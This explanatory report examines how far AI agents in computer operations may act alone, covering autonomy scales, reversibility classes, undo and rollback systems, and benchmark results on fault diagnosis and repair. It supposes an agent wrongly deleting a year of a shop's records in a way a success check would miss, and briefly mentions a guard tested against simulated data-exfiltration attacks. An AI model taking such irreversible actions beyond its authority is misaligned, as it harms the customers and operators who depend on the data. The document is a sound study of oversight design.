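# How much autonomy to give AI agents in operations when their actions cannot be undone

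## What does an operator hand over to an agent?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to inspect or change something outside itself. In computer operations, that something is a live service, such as a payment system or a shop's database. On-call engineers keep these services working. Their job resembles that of a pilot or a power station control-room worker, and researchers who study how people work with machines call all of them operators.

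When a service breaks, the operator does two kinds of work. Diagnosis means finding out what is wrong and why, mainly by reading the state of the system. Remediation means changing the system to end the fault, either by restoring service for the time being (mitigation) or by removing the cause (repair). Agents now do some of both. Google uses an agent called AI Operator as the first responder to alerts in its own systems, and Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, report that it has handled thousands of incidents. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping large services running.)

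Some fixes destroy data, disclose information or interrupt a service in ways that nobody can undo. An operator who uses an agent therefore has to decide which parts of the work to hand over, and needs a way to describe them. Engineers have been proposing such descriptions since the 1970s.

### A database that is running out of disk

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in one production database, the copy that real customers use. At two in the morning, the database's 2,000-gigabyte disk is 94% full and filling at 20 gigabytes an hour. The remaining 120 gigabytes will be gone by eight o'clock, and customers will be unable to order because the database will have no room to write.

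The first step is detection, when a monitoring rule is triggered by the shrinking disk space and pages the engineer on call. The next step is diagnosis. A new release of the shop's software may be writing far too many audit records, or a replica (a second copy of the database that follows every change to the first) may have stopped reading the log of changes, so that the main database keeps every entry until the replica catches up. The engineer then chooses a remedy, someone approves it, and a person or program carries it out. The last step is to check that the disk has stopped filling and that orders still go through.

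The engineer has four options. Throttling writes makes the storage fill more slowly, but it also slows the shop. Adding storage costs money and doesn't fix the cause. Failing over to the replica makes it the main copy, with a short interruption, but the newest orders may be missing if the replica is behind. Deleting old data frees space, though in many databases only after a further clean-up step, and the data can't be recovered without a good backup.

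The choice depends heavily on the diagnosis. If the replica has stalled, failing over to it is a very bad idea. If audit records are filling the disk, failing over probably achieves nothing, because the replica holds the same records.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on remote-controlled submersibles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person controls the arms and sensors of an undersea vehicle, and how the degree of automation affects that control. Their scale has ten levels. In the wording that later writers usually cite, and with the full disk as the case, it runs roughly like this:

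1. The computer gives no help, and the engineer decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one, such as adding storage.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the engineer approves.
6. It gives the engineer a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the engineer afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the engineer only on request.
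9. It acts, and tells the engineer only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the engineer.

An approval gate, where an agent must wait for a person's consent, belongs at level 5. At level 6, the agent proceeds unless someone objects. If an engineer sleeps through a message about a planned deletion, the deletion therefore goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

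The scale covers a decision and the action that follows from it, but has no separate levels for the reading and reasoning that come first. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let each of these four stages have its own level of automation. The table below applies their model to an engineer who lets an agent diagnose the full disk but handles the fix personally.

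| Step | Stage | Who does it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Gathering information | A monitoring rule raises the alert; the agent collects disk statistics and logs without asking | 7 |
| Diagnosis | Analysing information | The agent works out what is filling the disk and reports it | 7 |
| Choice of remedy | Choosing an action | The engineer weighs the four remedies | 1 |
| Approval | Choosing an action | The engineer, or a senior colleague | 1 |
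| Execution | Carrying out the action | The engineer types the commands | 1 |
| Check of recovery | Gathering and analysing again | The agent watches the disk and the flow of orders | 7 |

The wording of the ten levels fits the first two stages only loosely. In those stages, a 7 means that the agent reads and interprets information on its own initiative and then reports.

"Diagnosis delegated, remedy retained" is thus a profile of four values, 7, 7, 1 and 1. Suppose another engineer diagnoses the fault by hand and then starts a clean-up tool, which picks the data to delete and deletes it without asking. That profile is 1, 1, 7 and 7. Both profiles average 4, but neither arrangement matches level 4, where the computer suggests one option. The average also does not show that only the clean-up tool can destroy the shop's records.

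Researchers use one measure, the degree of automation, to summarize how much of the work the automation does. It rises when the automation handles later stages and when it has more authority within a stage, so the clean-up tool ranks above the diagnosing agent. This measure helps studies compare many systems, but an engineer deciding what to hand over still needs the four values.

Profiles also show changes that don't affect permissions. If the agent adds "I suggest deleting last year's audit records" to its report, the third value rises from 1 to 4. The engineer still types every command, but now considers the four remedies after the agent has recommended one.

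### Levels for AI agents

Google's reliability engineers use their own scale, which assigns each of five functions to either people or automation. The table below presents the scale as described by Papapanagiotou and colleagues. It treats the third function as approval, as their text does, although their own table labels it "Mitigate".

| Level | Left to automation | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
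| L0, manual | Monitoring | Investigation, approval, actuation, self-direction |
| L1, assisted | Monitoring, investigation | Approval, actuation, self-direction |
| L2, partial | Monitoring, investigation, actuation | Approval, self-direction |
| L3, high | Everything but self-direction | Self-direction |
| L4, full | All five functions | Nothing |

Actuating means carrying out the change. Self-directing means planning a series of actions, watching their effects and trying something else if they fail, until the system is stable again. (The L0 row shows automated monitoring, although the text describes L0 as entirely human work.) At L1, the agent diagnoses the full disk and the engineer does the rest. At L2, the agent may add the storage once the engineer agrees, and at L3 it may do so without asking, within set limits.

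Each Google level is a short name for a profile. Five functions with two possible holders each allow 32 combinations, and the table lists five. It leaves out, for example, a useful combination in which an engineer diagnoses the fault, decides on a failover and tells an agent to carry it out.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user still has to do. At level 1 the user is an "operator", a narrower use of the word than usual, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The engineer might check recent software releases while the agent reads the database logs, and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for knowledge or preferences, such as whether slower orders would be acceptable for an hour, and the engineer may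 have no direct way to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

The same level number means different things on different scales. An agent that waits for consent before it adds storage is at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten, at L2 on Google's scale and roughly at level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. The role names can mislead too. *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium from 2026, includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A contract or safety policy that permits "level 3" therefore means very little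 unless it names the scale.

### Autonomy and agency

All these scales mainly describe who decides, and much less what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues separate the two. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers let an agent work without its user. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and the agent's tools limit it. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy and low agency. In operations, autonomy depends on who authorises an action, and agency depends on what the available tools can do.

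People choose how much autonomy and agency an agent has. Designers can limit a very capable agent's autonomy by making it ask for approval before each step, and an engineer can lower its agency by giving it a database account that cannot delete data.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) places autonomy and agency on separate axes with five levels each. Agency runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access, to making final changes in authoritative records. An "autonomous monitor" works with little or no supervision but can only read. The paper's example is an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings, and an agent that investigates a full disk at two in the morning also fits the description. A "supertool" has powerful and often irreversible capabilities but acts only when a person triggers each step. The failover missing from Google's table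 belongs in the supertool category.

They also argue that the axes constrain each other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct its errors, and so the less its tools should be able to affect. They offer this as a qualitative judgement, without a formula. Their more useful point for irreversible actions is that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself and the cost of rolling it back, not on who approved it. If the engineer approves the deletion of the wrong records, those records are as lost as if the agent had acted alone.

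Read-only access greatly reduces the harm an agent can do, but doesn't eliminate it. An agent that can read customer records can disclose them. It can also use up disk space, because many databases write temporary files when a query sorts more data than fits in memory. A careless diagnostic query could use up part of the shop's remaining 120 gigabytes.

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the separation in working equipment in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. They deploy agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The agents reach the instruments through tool servers, programs that each offer a fixed set of commands. One of these servers has a command that reads a device and another that sets it. The second command moves hardware immediately, and the server has no approval step. Its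 designers left approval to the harness, the software that runs the model and passes on its requests, because the human operator works there and because separate approval rules in every server would become inconsistent. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a harness without a confirmation step will move hardware with no human review.

They prefer to separate reading from writing with a gateway between the agent and the control system that is read-only by default, because no change to the agent's code can lift that restriction. The database account without permission to delete works on the same principle. It blocks a deletion even when the agent has misunderstood its instructions, whereas an approval gate blocks one only if the reviewer notices the mistake.

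### The quarrel over numbered levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommends that the department abandon levels of autonomy. The board's task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them "counter-productive". In its view, they focused on the computer rather than on its joint work with the operator. They also implied that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission, when in practice many functions run at once, each with its own division of labour between computer and operator.

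The same happens with the full disk. A sensible engineer may throttle writes straight away to gain time, while the agent carries on with the diagnosis. The human has then started remediation before the agent has finished diagnosing, so the work is split between them and the six steps are also out of order.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) built on the Board's report in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They distinguish self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can manage by itself, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. A machine can be low on one and high on the other, so machines can't be clearly ranked on a single scale. NASA's early Mars rovers had more capability than their controllers dared to use, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. An example of the reverse, over-trust, would be an agent that may delete audit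 records but cannot tell which ones the shop must keep by law.

Their deeper objection is that a level scale leaves out interdependence. It implies that a designer can give a person's task to a machine and leave everything else unchanged, but they argue that automating a subtask creates new dependencies between person and machine. Before the agent arrived, the engineer who read the logs would have noticed in passing that the replica was hours behind. Now the agent reads them, and if it reports only what is filling the disk, the engineer may choose a failover without knowing about the lag that rules it out. The agent has to report what matters for the engineer's choice, and the engineer has to know what the agent looked at and what it skipped. The label "L1" doesn't cover these needs or the out-of-the-loop problem, which is that people who only watch automation tend to take over from it slowly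 and badly.

Some researchers also doubt the scientific use of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can disagree with what observers see. They want research to move from constrained artificial tasks to the problems of real operating environments. This is a reason to be cautious about the four-stage model too, even though it sorts the steps of the example neatly.

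Still, the Defense Science Board was specifically criticizing the military services for turning levels into roadmaps, with each level a milestone for engineers to reach. The Board notes that Sheridan's taxonomy began as a vocabulary for describing the state of interaction at a given time in a mission. The Board's criticism does not rule out using levels to record who may do what.

Current defenders of autonomy levels use them this way. At Google, an agent starts at L2, where a person approves each change, and moves up only for specific, well-bounded scenarios, after sustained success against incident data that human experts have checked. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates that cap the level at which an agent may run. A certificate would hold only for a given set of tools and a given environment, and the developer would have to renew it if, for example, the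 agent gained a tool that can alter a database. They also suggest measuring the level by finding the least human help an agent needs to reach a set success rate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, requires stricter governance at the higher ones, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulation is already based on. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) likewise builds its five levels from dimensions of authority.

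The argument for autonomy levels is largely administrative. Somebody has to define what an agent may do, and a short scale makes those permissions easy to state, audit and revoke. The scale does not address Bradshaw and colleagues' point about interdependence, so the operator has to decide separately what the agent must report and to whom.

Much of the remaining conflict goes away if levels of autonomy are assigned to actions rather than to the agent. Google already does this partly. Its AI Operator needs approval for critical operations but acts alone in minor incidents, so one agent holds two levels at once, much as the Board said real systems do. In the shop's case, the agent might read the database's statistics and add up to 200 gigabytes of storage without asking, but need the engineer's consent for throttling or a failover, and have no tool that deletes. The engineer would remain answerable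 for all of it because, as Bradshaw and colleagues put it, only people decide how to delegate authority to machines and bear responsibility for what follows.

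## What makes an action irreversible, and how much can be undone?

An operator needs to know which mistakes are reversible before they can sensibly give an agent different authority for different actions. An action is irreversible if the people and tools available cannot undo its effects or acceptably compensate for them. Whether they can depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting last year's audit records is irreversible for a shop with no backup, but a shop that copied them to another disk an hour earlier can restore them with little trouble.

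### Three conditions and five classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. A version history or a copy made beforehand must hold the full earlier state. Whoever acts must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help, so a perfect backup is not enough if an agent lacks permission to restore it. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

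They sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that meets all three conditions | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known follow-up step that leads to a state people accept as equivalent, and whose cost is limited and can be worked out beforehand | Ask first, unless the cost fits a budget approved in advance |
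| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort with no clear limit; this class also takes in changes to access rights, credentials, availability and physical equipment | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists: the action disclosed something, destroyed the only copy or had another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

An action with several effects takes the highest class among them, and any call the classifier does not recognise counts as R4. The classes describe actions that work as requested, so they don't cover malfunctions. They also don't measure severity. An R2 action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

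The line between R1 and R2 separates restoration from compensation. Restoration brings back the earlier state, while compensation produces a different state that is good enough, as a refund does. The two states may differ only slightly. When Waghmare and Sufi created and then dropped a table with automatic row numbering in SQLite, a small database program, an empty internal table for the numbering remained.

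For the shop's full disk, the classes come out roughly like this:

| Remedy | What limits recovery | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle writes | The engineer can reset the limit, but not bring back customers who gave up | R1 if the shop only slows a little, R3 if customers cannot order |
| Add storage | The money is gone, and many cloud services can enlarge a disk but not shrink it | R2 |
| Fail over to the replica | The service is interrupted, and the newest orders may be missing | R3, or R4 if the replica is behind and nobody can recover those orders from the old disk |
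| Delete old data | Recovery needs a complete copy somewhere else | R4 without a copy, R1 if the agent has one and may restore it |

The policy for R2 permits a pre-approved budget, which here lets the agent add as much as 200 gigabytes without asking. The deletion row shows why a command can't be classified by its name alone.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme with four classes. If an agent has already booked a ticket when its user changes the plan, cancelling costs a fee, and even a better model or planner can't avoid that fee once the booking exists. The paper's proof of this follows almost directly from its definitions, so it isn't a deep result, but it draws attention to the tools. An organisation can limit the harm from mistakes by adding a cancel command, making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until last.

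### How far to trust a rating

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They rated 62.1% of the tools R0 and 21.5% R4. Only 49 tools were R1 or R2. More than half of the 203 tools that change something were R4. These are draft ratings made with AI assistance, and the percentages count each tool once, regardless of how often agents use it.

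The protocol also lets a tool's maker attach hints, for example that the tool is read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools they could compare. The hint-based class differed from their own rating for 118 tools, and was higher for 85 and lower for 33. This is partly because no combination of hints can express compensation. An approval rule based only on the hints would have let through 20 tools that the registry marks as needing approval.

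The registry's own ratings are also questionable. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry's, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. This was not an independent check, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Still, the review raised the ratings of 30 of the 31 tools that the registry lists as R1, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

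Some of the disagreement was about who can carry out the recovery and what counts as an outsider seeing the change. Throttling raises the second question, because customers notice slow pages. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notice, but a stricter reader would not rate throttling R1. In class R1, an agent may change a system first and tell people later, so an operator should test any R1 rating on the actual system before relying on it.

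### Restoring the old state can erase new work

Restoring even a perfect copy of the earlier state can be dangerous, because other people may have changed the system since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer then edited a different paragraph, and the test program restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work.

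They also tried two more careful methods. One restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. It preserved the later work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. The other is a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but it stopped and changed nothing when both edits were on the same line.

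Databases have the same problem. In another test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to exactly its starting state but destroyed the row. A recovery test that only compares the database with its earlier state would have passed. All these tests applied changes one after another, so they don't show what happens when someone makes a change during recovery.

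Suppose the shop's agent deletes the wrong orders at 2:10, and nobody notices until 9:00. Restoring the whole database to 2:09 would bring back the deleted orders but erase every order placed since. A more careful engineer would restore the backup on a separate machine and copy only the missing rows into the live database.

An older approach is to restore everything and then repeat the later work. Brown and Patterson built an e-mail store that logs what its users do (*Undo for Operators*, 2003). After an operator rewinds the system and repairs the fault, the store replays the logged actions and compensates for any inconsistencies that users can see. The log held days or weeks of activity on a single disk. A shop could replay orders in a similar way, but it would have to avoid charging customers again.

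Software releases have their own version of the later-writer problem. If a new release floods the shop's disk with audit records, the shop can go back to the previous release, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that this becomes very risky when AI-written code arrives quickly and dozens of changes have followed the faulty one. Rolling back may also remove bug fixes and security patches. They call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem", after the requests programmers make to merge a change into shared code.

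Google's answer is to act on the faulty change alone. Engineers can use a feature flag, a switch that turns off one piece of code without a new release, or they can fix forward by releasing a patch on top of the current version. But someone must have built the flag before the incident, and a patch written during an outage is itself a new change that could be wrong.

### Undo and retry in STRATUS

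*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent system that repairs cloud services without human help and includes undo. It works on Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail. Separate agents handle detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undo, and the detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

The system measures how bad a state *s* is with a severity score:

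μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. A repair attempt then goes as follows:

1. The mitigation agent takes a lock, so that no other STRATUS agent can change anything.
2. It records the current state and its severity.
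3. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands. For each change, STRATUS puts the action and the earlier state of the affected object on a stack.
4. It measures severity again. If the system has not crashed and severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
5. Otherwise, the undo agent works back through the stack, starting with the latest change, and restores each object.
6. If the fault remains, the mitigation agent tries another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

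In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, the agent shuts down every copy of a faulty program, installs a new version and starts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 22 during the work, then falls to 11, so the change stays. In another, the agent installs a bad version and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. The undo agent brings severity back to 15.

Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity after each transaction never exceeds its starting value. A transaction is kept only if it has not raised severity, and undoing a failed one restores the state before it. In their tests, undoing failed transactions let the agent solve nine of 13 problems in one benchmark, compared with three when it retried without undoing, but made no difference in a second benchmark.

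The guarantee covers only the states that other agents see between transactions, but customers also experience the 24 and the 30. Severity also includes only what the system measures. If an agent deleted last year's orders to free space on the shop's disk, the disk alert would clear, severity would fall and the deletion would pass the no-worse rule.

To prevent this, STRATUS has a different rule, which rejects any action that has no undo or replaces it with one that does. For example, it turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. The proof assumes that undo is exact, so it doesn't cover these cases, which include changes to rows in a shop's database. The lock also doesn't stop customers and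 engineers from making changes during a transaction, so the later-writer problem remains.

### Compensation, dry runs, delayed deletion and backups

When an action cannot be undone exactly, a system can plan in advance how to compensate for it. Zhai and colleagues connect their scheme to the saga, a pattern the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps that take effect one at a time, each with a compensating action. To fulfil an order, a shop might charge the card, reserve a coat and book a courier. If the courier booking fails, the saga releases the coat and then refunds the card.

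Other people can see each step before the saga finishes. A second customer may have found the coat sold out and bought one elsewhere, and releasing the coat won't bring that customer back. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the customer has closed the card account. Some steps have no compensating action at all, such as sending one customer's address to another.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a change can be undone before an agent makes it. A person first writes down which tools reverse or compensate for which others, and how much each reversal loses. Before each change, the program searches these rules for an undo sequence and gives it the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. The program refuses the change if the score is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues warn that finding a sequence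 does not prove that recovery will work. In simulated customer-service tasks, the check raised average task scores in eight of 18 combinations of model and subject area, and often lowered them for stronger models. Those task scores measure task completion, not harm prevented.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Google requires a dry-run mode in every system that agents may change, and STRATUS uses the one in Kubernetes where it can. Dry runs catch malformed commands and can reveal a surprisingly large blast radius, meaning how many users, services or records the action would affect. They are much worse at predicting what happens next. Kubernetes will accept a dry run that names a program image that doesn't exist, because it doesn't try to fetch the image until the change is real, and Chen and colleagues saw their agent invent image names. A dry run of a deletion can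 show that it would remove 40 million audit records, but not that the law requires the shop to keep them. The system can also change between the dry run and the real command.

With delayed deletion, the system hides data at first and destroys it only after a waiting period, perhaps 30 days. That gives people time to notice a mistake, but the protection ends with the waiting period, whether or not anyone has looked. Delayed deletion also works poorly when a disk is full, because the hidden data still takes up space. Moving the data to another disk, as STRATUS does with files, frees the space and keeps the data, if the other disk has room.

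Backups protect against more kinds of mistake, but restoring from them is slower. Copying back the shop's 1,880-gigabyte database at 200 megabytes a second would take more than two and a half hours. A nightly backup also misses any changes made since it last ran, and an agent whose account can delete backups may destroy both the data and the copy. Even a complete, tested backup cannot undo a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi let a copy lower an action's class only if the system confirms before the action that the copy exists. If copying fails, the action returns to its original class.

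### How often undo exists, and how often it works

Research on agents has paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks, and found that 27 offer any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that correct an agent's own memory, reverse a half-finished job or reverse effects in the outside world. Ding and colleagues report that rollback of outside effects, which the shop would need after a bad deletion, is rarer still.

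*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's actions can usually be undone only within its own workspace. The system it describes restores both the agent's working context and its workspace files to an earlier point. This improved success rates on long engineering tasks, but the system cannot undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to programs running elsewhere.

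*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects public reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent products and frameworks. Of the 128 reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and ten are unclear. Rollback fully worked in one of 15 reports. In one of the failures, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it, a small example of the later-writer problem. None of the 38 products and frameworks could compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems.

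The reports are better evidence of how undo fails than of how often it fails, so these numbers are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is complaints on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and people seldom complain when undo works. Logs did comparatively well, leading to full recovery in seven of 25 reports and never failing outright, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair it themselves.

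### Diagnosis has side effects too

By the registry's count, most tools only read, but diagnosis is not always R0, because a tool labelled as read-only may still change something. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database command beginning with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may call a function that makes changes. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a SELECT command can stop the server from keeping the log of changes that a stalled replica still needs. This frees disk space, but the replica usually cannot catch up afterwards, and someone has to rebuild it.

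Even genuine reads add load, which is a particular problem during an outage. Google's AI Alert agents search monitoring data, logs, change records and maps of service dependencies in parallel, usually within about two minutes. On the shop's database, a query that counts audit records by day may read hundreds of gigabytes and compete with customers' orders for the same disk. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore require rate limits for agents and automatic cut-offs for runaway loops. The STRATUS proof assumes that reading leaves severity unchanged, which is false if a query is heavy enough to slow the service.

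Logs often contain passwords, access tokens and customers' details. An agent that reads them may pass them to an outside model provider or copy them into its report. When Google's AI Operator cannot solve an incident, it posts its whole investigation history for the engineers who take over. Such a history is useful, but it can expose any secret the agent came across to everyone who can open the incident. The shop can replace a leaked password, but it has no way to undo the disclosure of a customer's address.

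Reading also makes later actions more dangerous, because it gives the agent something to leak. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, once an agent has read data, treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. They tested it on recordings of simulated attacks against an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In all 29 runs where they could identify the harmful action, the guard would have stopped it for approval. A simpler rule that separates reads from writes would have caught 18. The guard caught the other 11 because it treats a web page request as a possible leak, since an agent can put stolen data in the address it requests.

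Engineers restart programs to fix faults and to see whether they come back, but a restart can destroy evidence of the cause. Chen and colleagues note that engineers usually restore service first and look for the root cause afterwards, and that a restart can end a fault nobody has explained. Suppose a single runaway query is filling the shop's disk with temporary files. Restarting the database ends the query, removes the files and clears the alert, but it also erases the list of running queries. Unless the database was logging queries, nobody can tell which program sent this one or whether it will send it again. An agent can save the list in seconds before restarting the database. A full copy of the database's memory would preserve more, but it takes longer and needs a disk with enough free space.

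## How well do current agents diagnose faults, and how well do they fix them?

Even operators who know which actions are reversible need to know how often an agent will choose a wrong one. Researchers estimate this by deliberately breaking a test system and asking an agent to diagnose and fix it. When faults come one at a time, the better agents of 2026 succeed more than half the time at diagnosis and more than half the time at repair. They do much worse when faults are unfamiliar or overlap, and many of their successful fixes take more than one attempt.

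### One fault at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems. In each problem, an application runs on Kubernetes with simulated customers, and a program breaks something, for example by changing a network port, removing a setting or making a disk return errors. The agent has 30 minutes. It submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a fix without learning whether the diagnosis was right.

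A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about where the fault began, three about what the fault is and three about how far its effects reach. A diagnosis passes if at least seven of the answers are yes. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model agreed with a human expert on 95. A separate program grades the fix by checking whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

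Each agent attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it. Noise means brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another program crashing and restarting. The figures in brackets are for runs with noise. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and STRATUS is the repair system that undoes failed attempts and tries again.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis right | Fix worked | Both |
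|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6%) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 63.7% (61.9%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (61.1%) | 54.8% (39.6%) |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% (38.1%) | 40.4% (41.9%) | 27.4% (26.7%) |

Diagnosis rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and fix rates from 40.4% to 78.5%. Noise lowered every agent's diagnosis rate but had little effect on fix rates, except for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time.

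Clark and colleagues found that the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, even when it was only noise. In one problem, a program kept crashing because someone had changed the password of the database it used. The agents could see that the database accepted connections but the program couldn't log in. One agent considered the password several times but still concluded that a low memory limit was the cause. An agent with this habit might notice that the shop's audit records are growing and never check whether the replica has stalled.

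Unfamiliar faults caused a bigger drop than noise did. Of the 90 problems, 34 came from older benchmarks and 13 involved kinds of failure that those benchmarks lack. The share of quiet runs with both a correct diagnosis and a working fix fell from 60.8% on the first group to 28.2% on the second for Claude Code, from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex, and from 63.7% to 17.9% for STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6.

One of the new problems is a disk that sometimes returns errors. In nine runs by three agents, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed the application and never suggested that the hardware was faulty. Other new problems are metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the trigger has gone. For example, programs may retry failed requests too eagerly while a quota limits their processor time, so the retries keep the system too busy to recover. Agents usually found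 the retry setting, but none identified both the setting and the quota.

These percentages are rough because there were only 13 new problems. Claude Code both diagnosed and fixed the new problems correctly more often with noise (48.7%) than without it (28.2%), which is hard to explain except by chance. A more robust pattern is that Claude Code fixed about three quarters of the new problems in both conditions, although it correctly diagnosed only 38.5% without noise and 51.3% with it.

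### Fixes that follow a wrong diagnosis

Clark and colleagues also report how often a fix worked after a right diagnosis and after a wrong one. For Claude Code without noise, the rates were 83.6% and 54.1%. Over its 270 runs, that works out as follows:

| First diagnosis | Fix worked | Fix failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 164 | 32 | 196 |
| Wrong | 40 | 34 | 74 |
| Total | 204 | 66 | 270 |

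The same calculation in probabilities is:

- right diagnosis and working fix: 0.726 × 0.836 = 0.607
- wrong diagnosis and working fix: 0.274 × 0.541 = 0.148
- share of working fixes that followed a wrong diagnosis: 0.148 ÷ (0.607 + 0.148) = 0.196

About a fifth of Claude Code's successful fixes therefore followed a wrong first diagnosis. For STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, the share was about 30%.

In some of these fixes, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy, such as a restart, that happened to work. In others, the agent saw that the fault persisted, changed its mind and tried something else. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Some of the wrong diagnoses were also partly right, since a diagnosis can name the correct component and still fail the checklist.

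Retrying is safe only if the agent can undo each failed attempt. Suppose the agent decides that audit records are filling the shop's disk, and deletes last year's. The disk keeps filling, because the real cause is the log that the database is saving for a stalled replica. When the agent notices this, it disconnects the replica and the database recovers. SREGym's check would probably count a run like this as a success because the fault is gone and the system is healthy, even though the shop lost a year of records unnecessarily.

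When an action can't be undone, the operator needs to know how often the first attempt is right. SREGym's success rates don't separate first attempts from later ones, but the average of 1.9 attempts suggests that even a correct diagnosis often doesn't lead straight to the right fix. In the table, 32 of Claude Code's 66 failed fixes also followed a right diagnosis. If the faults that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix, the gap between the fix rates after right and wrong diagnoses (83.6% and 54.1%) overstates how much a right diagnosis helps.

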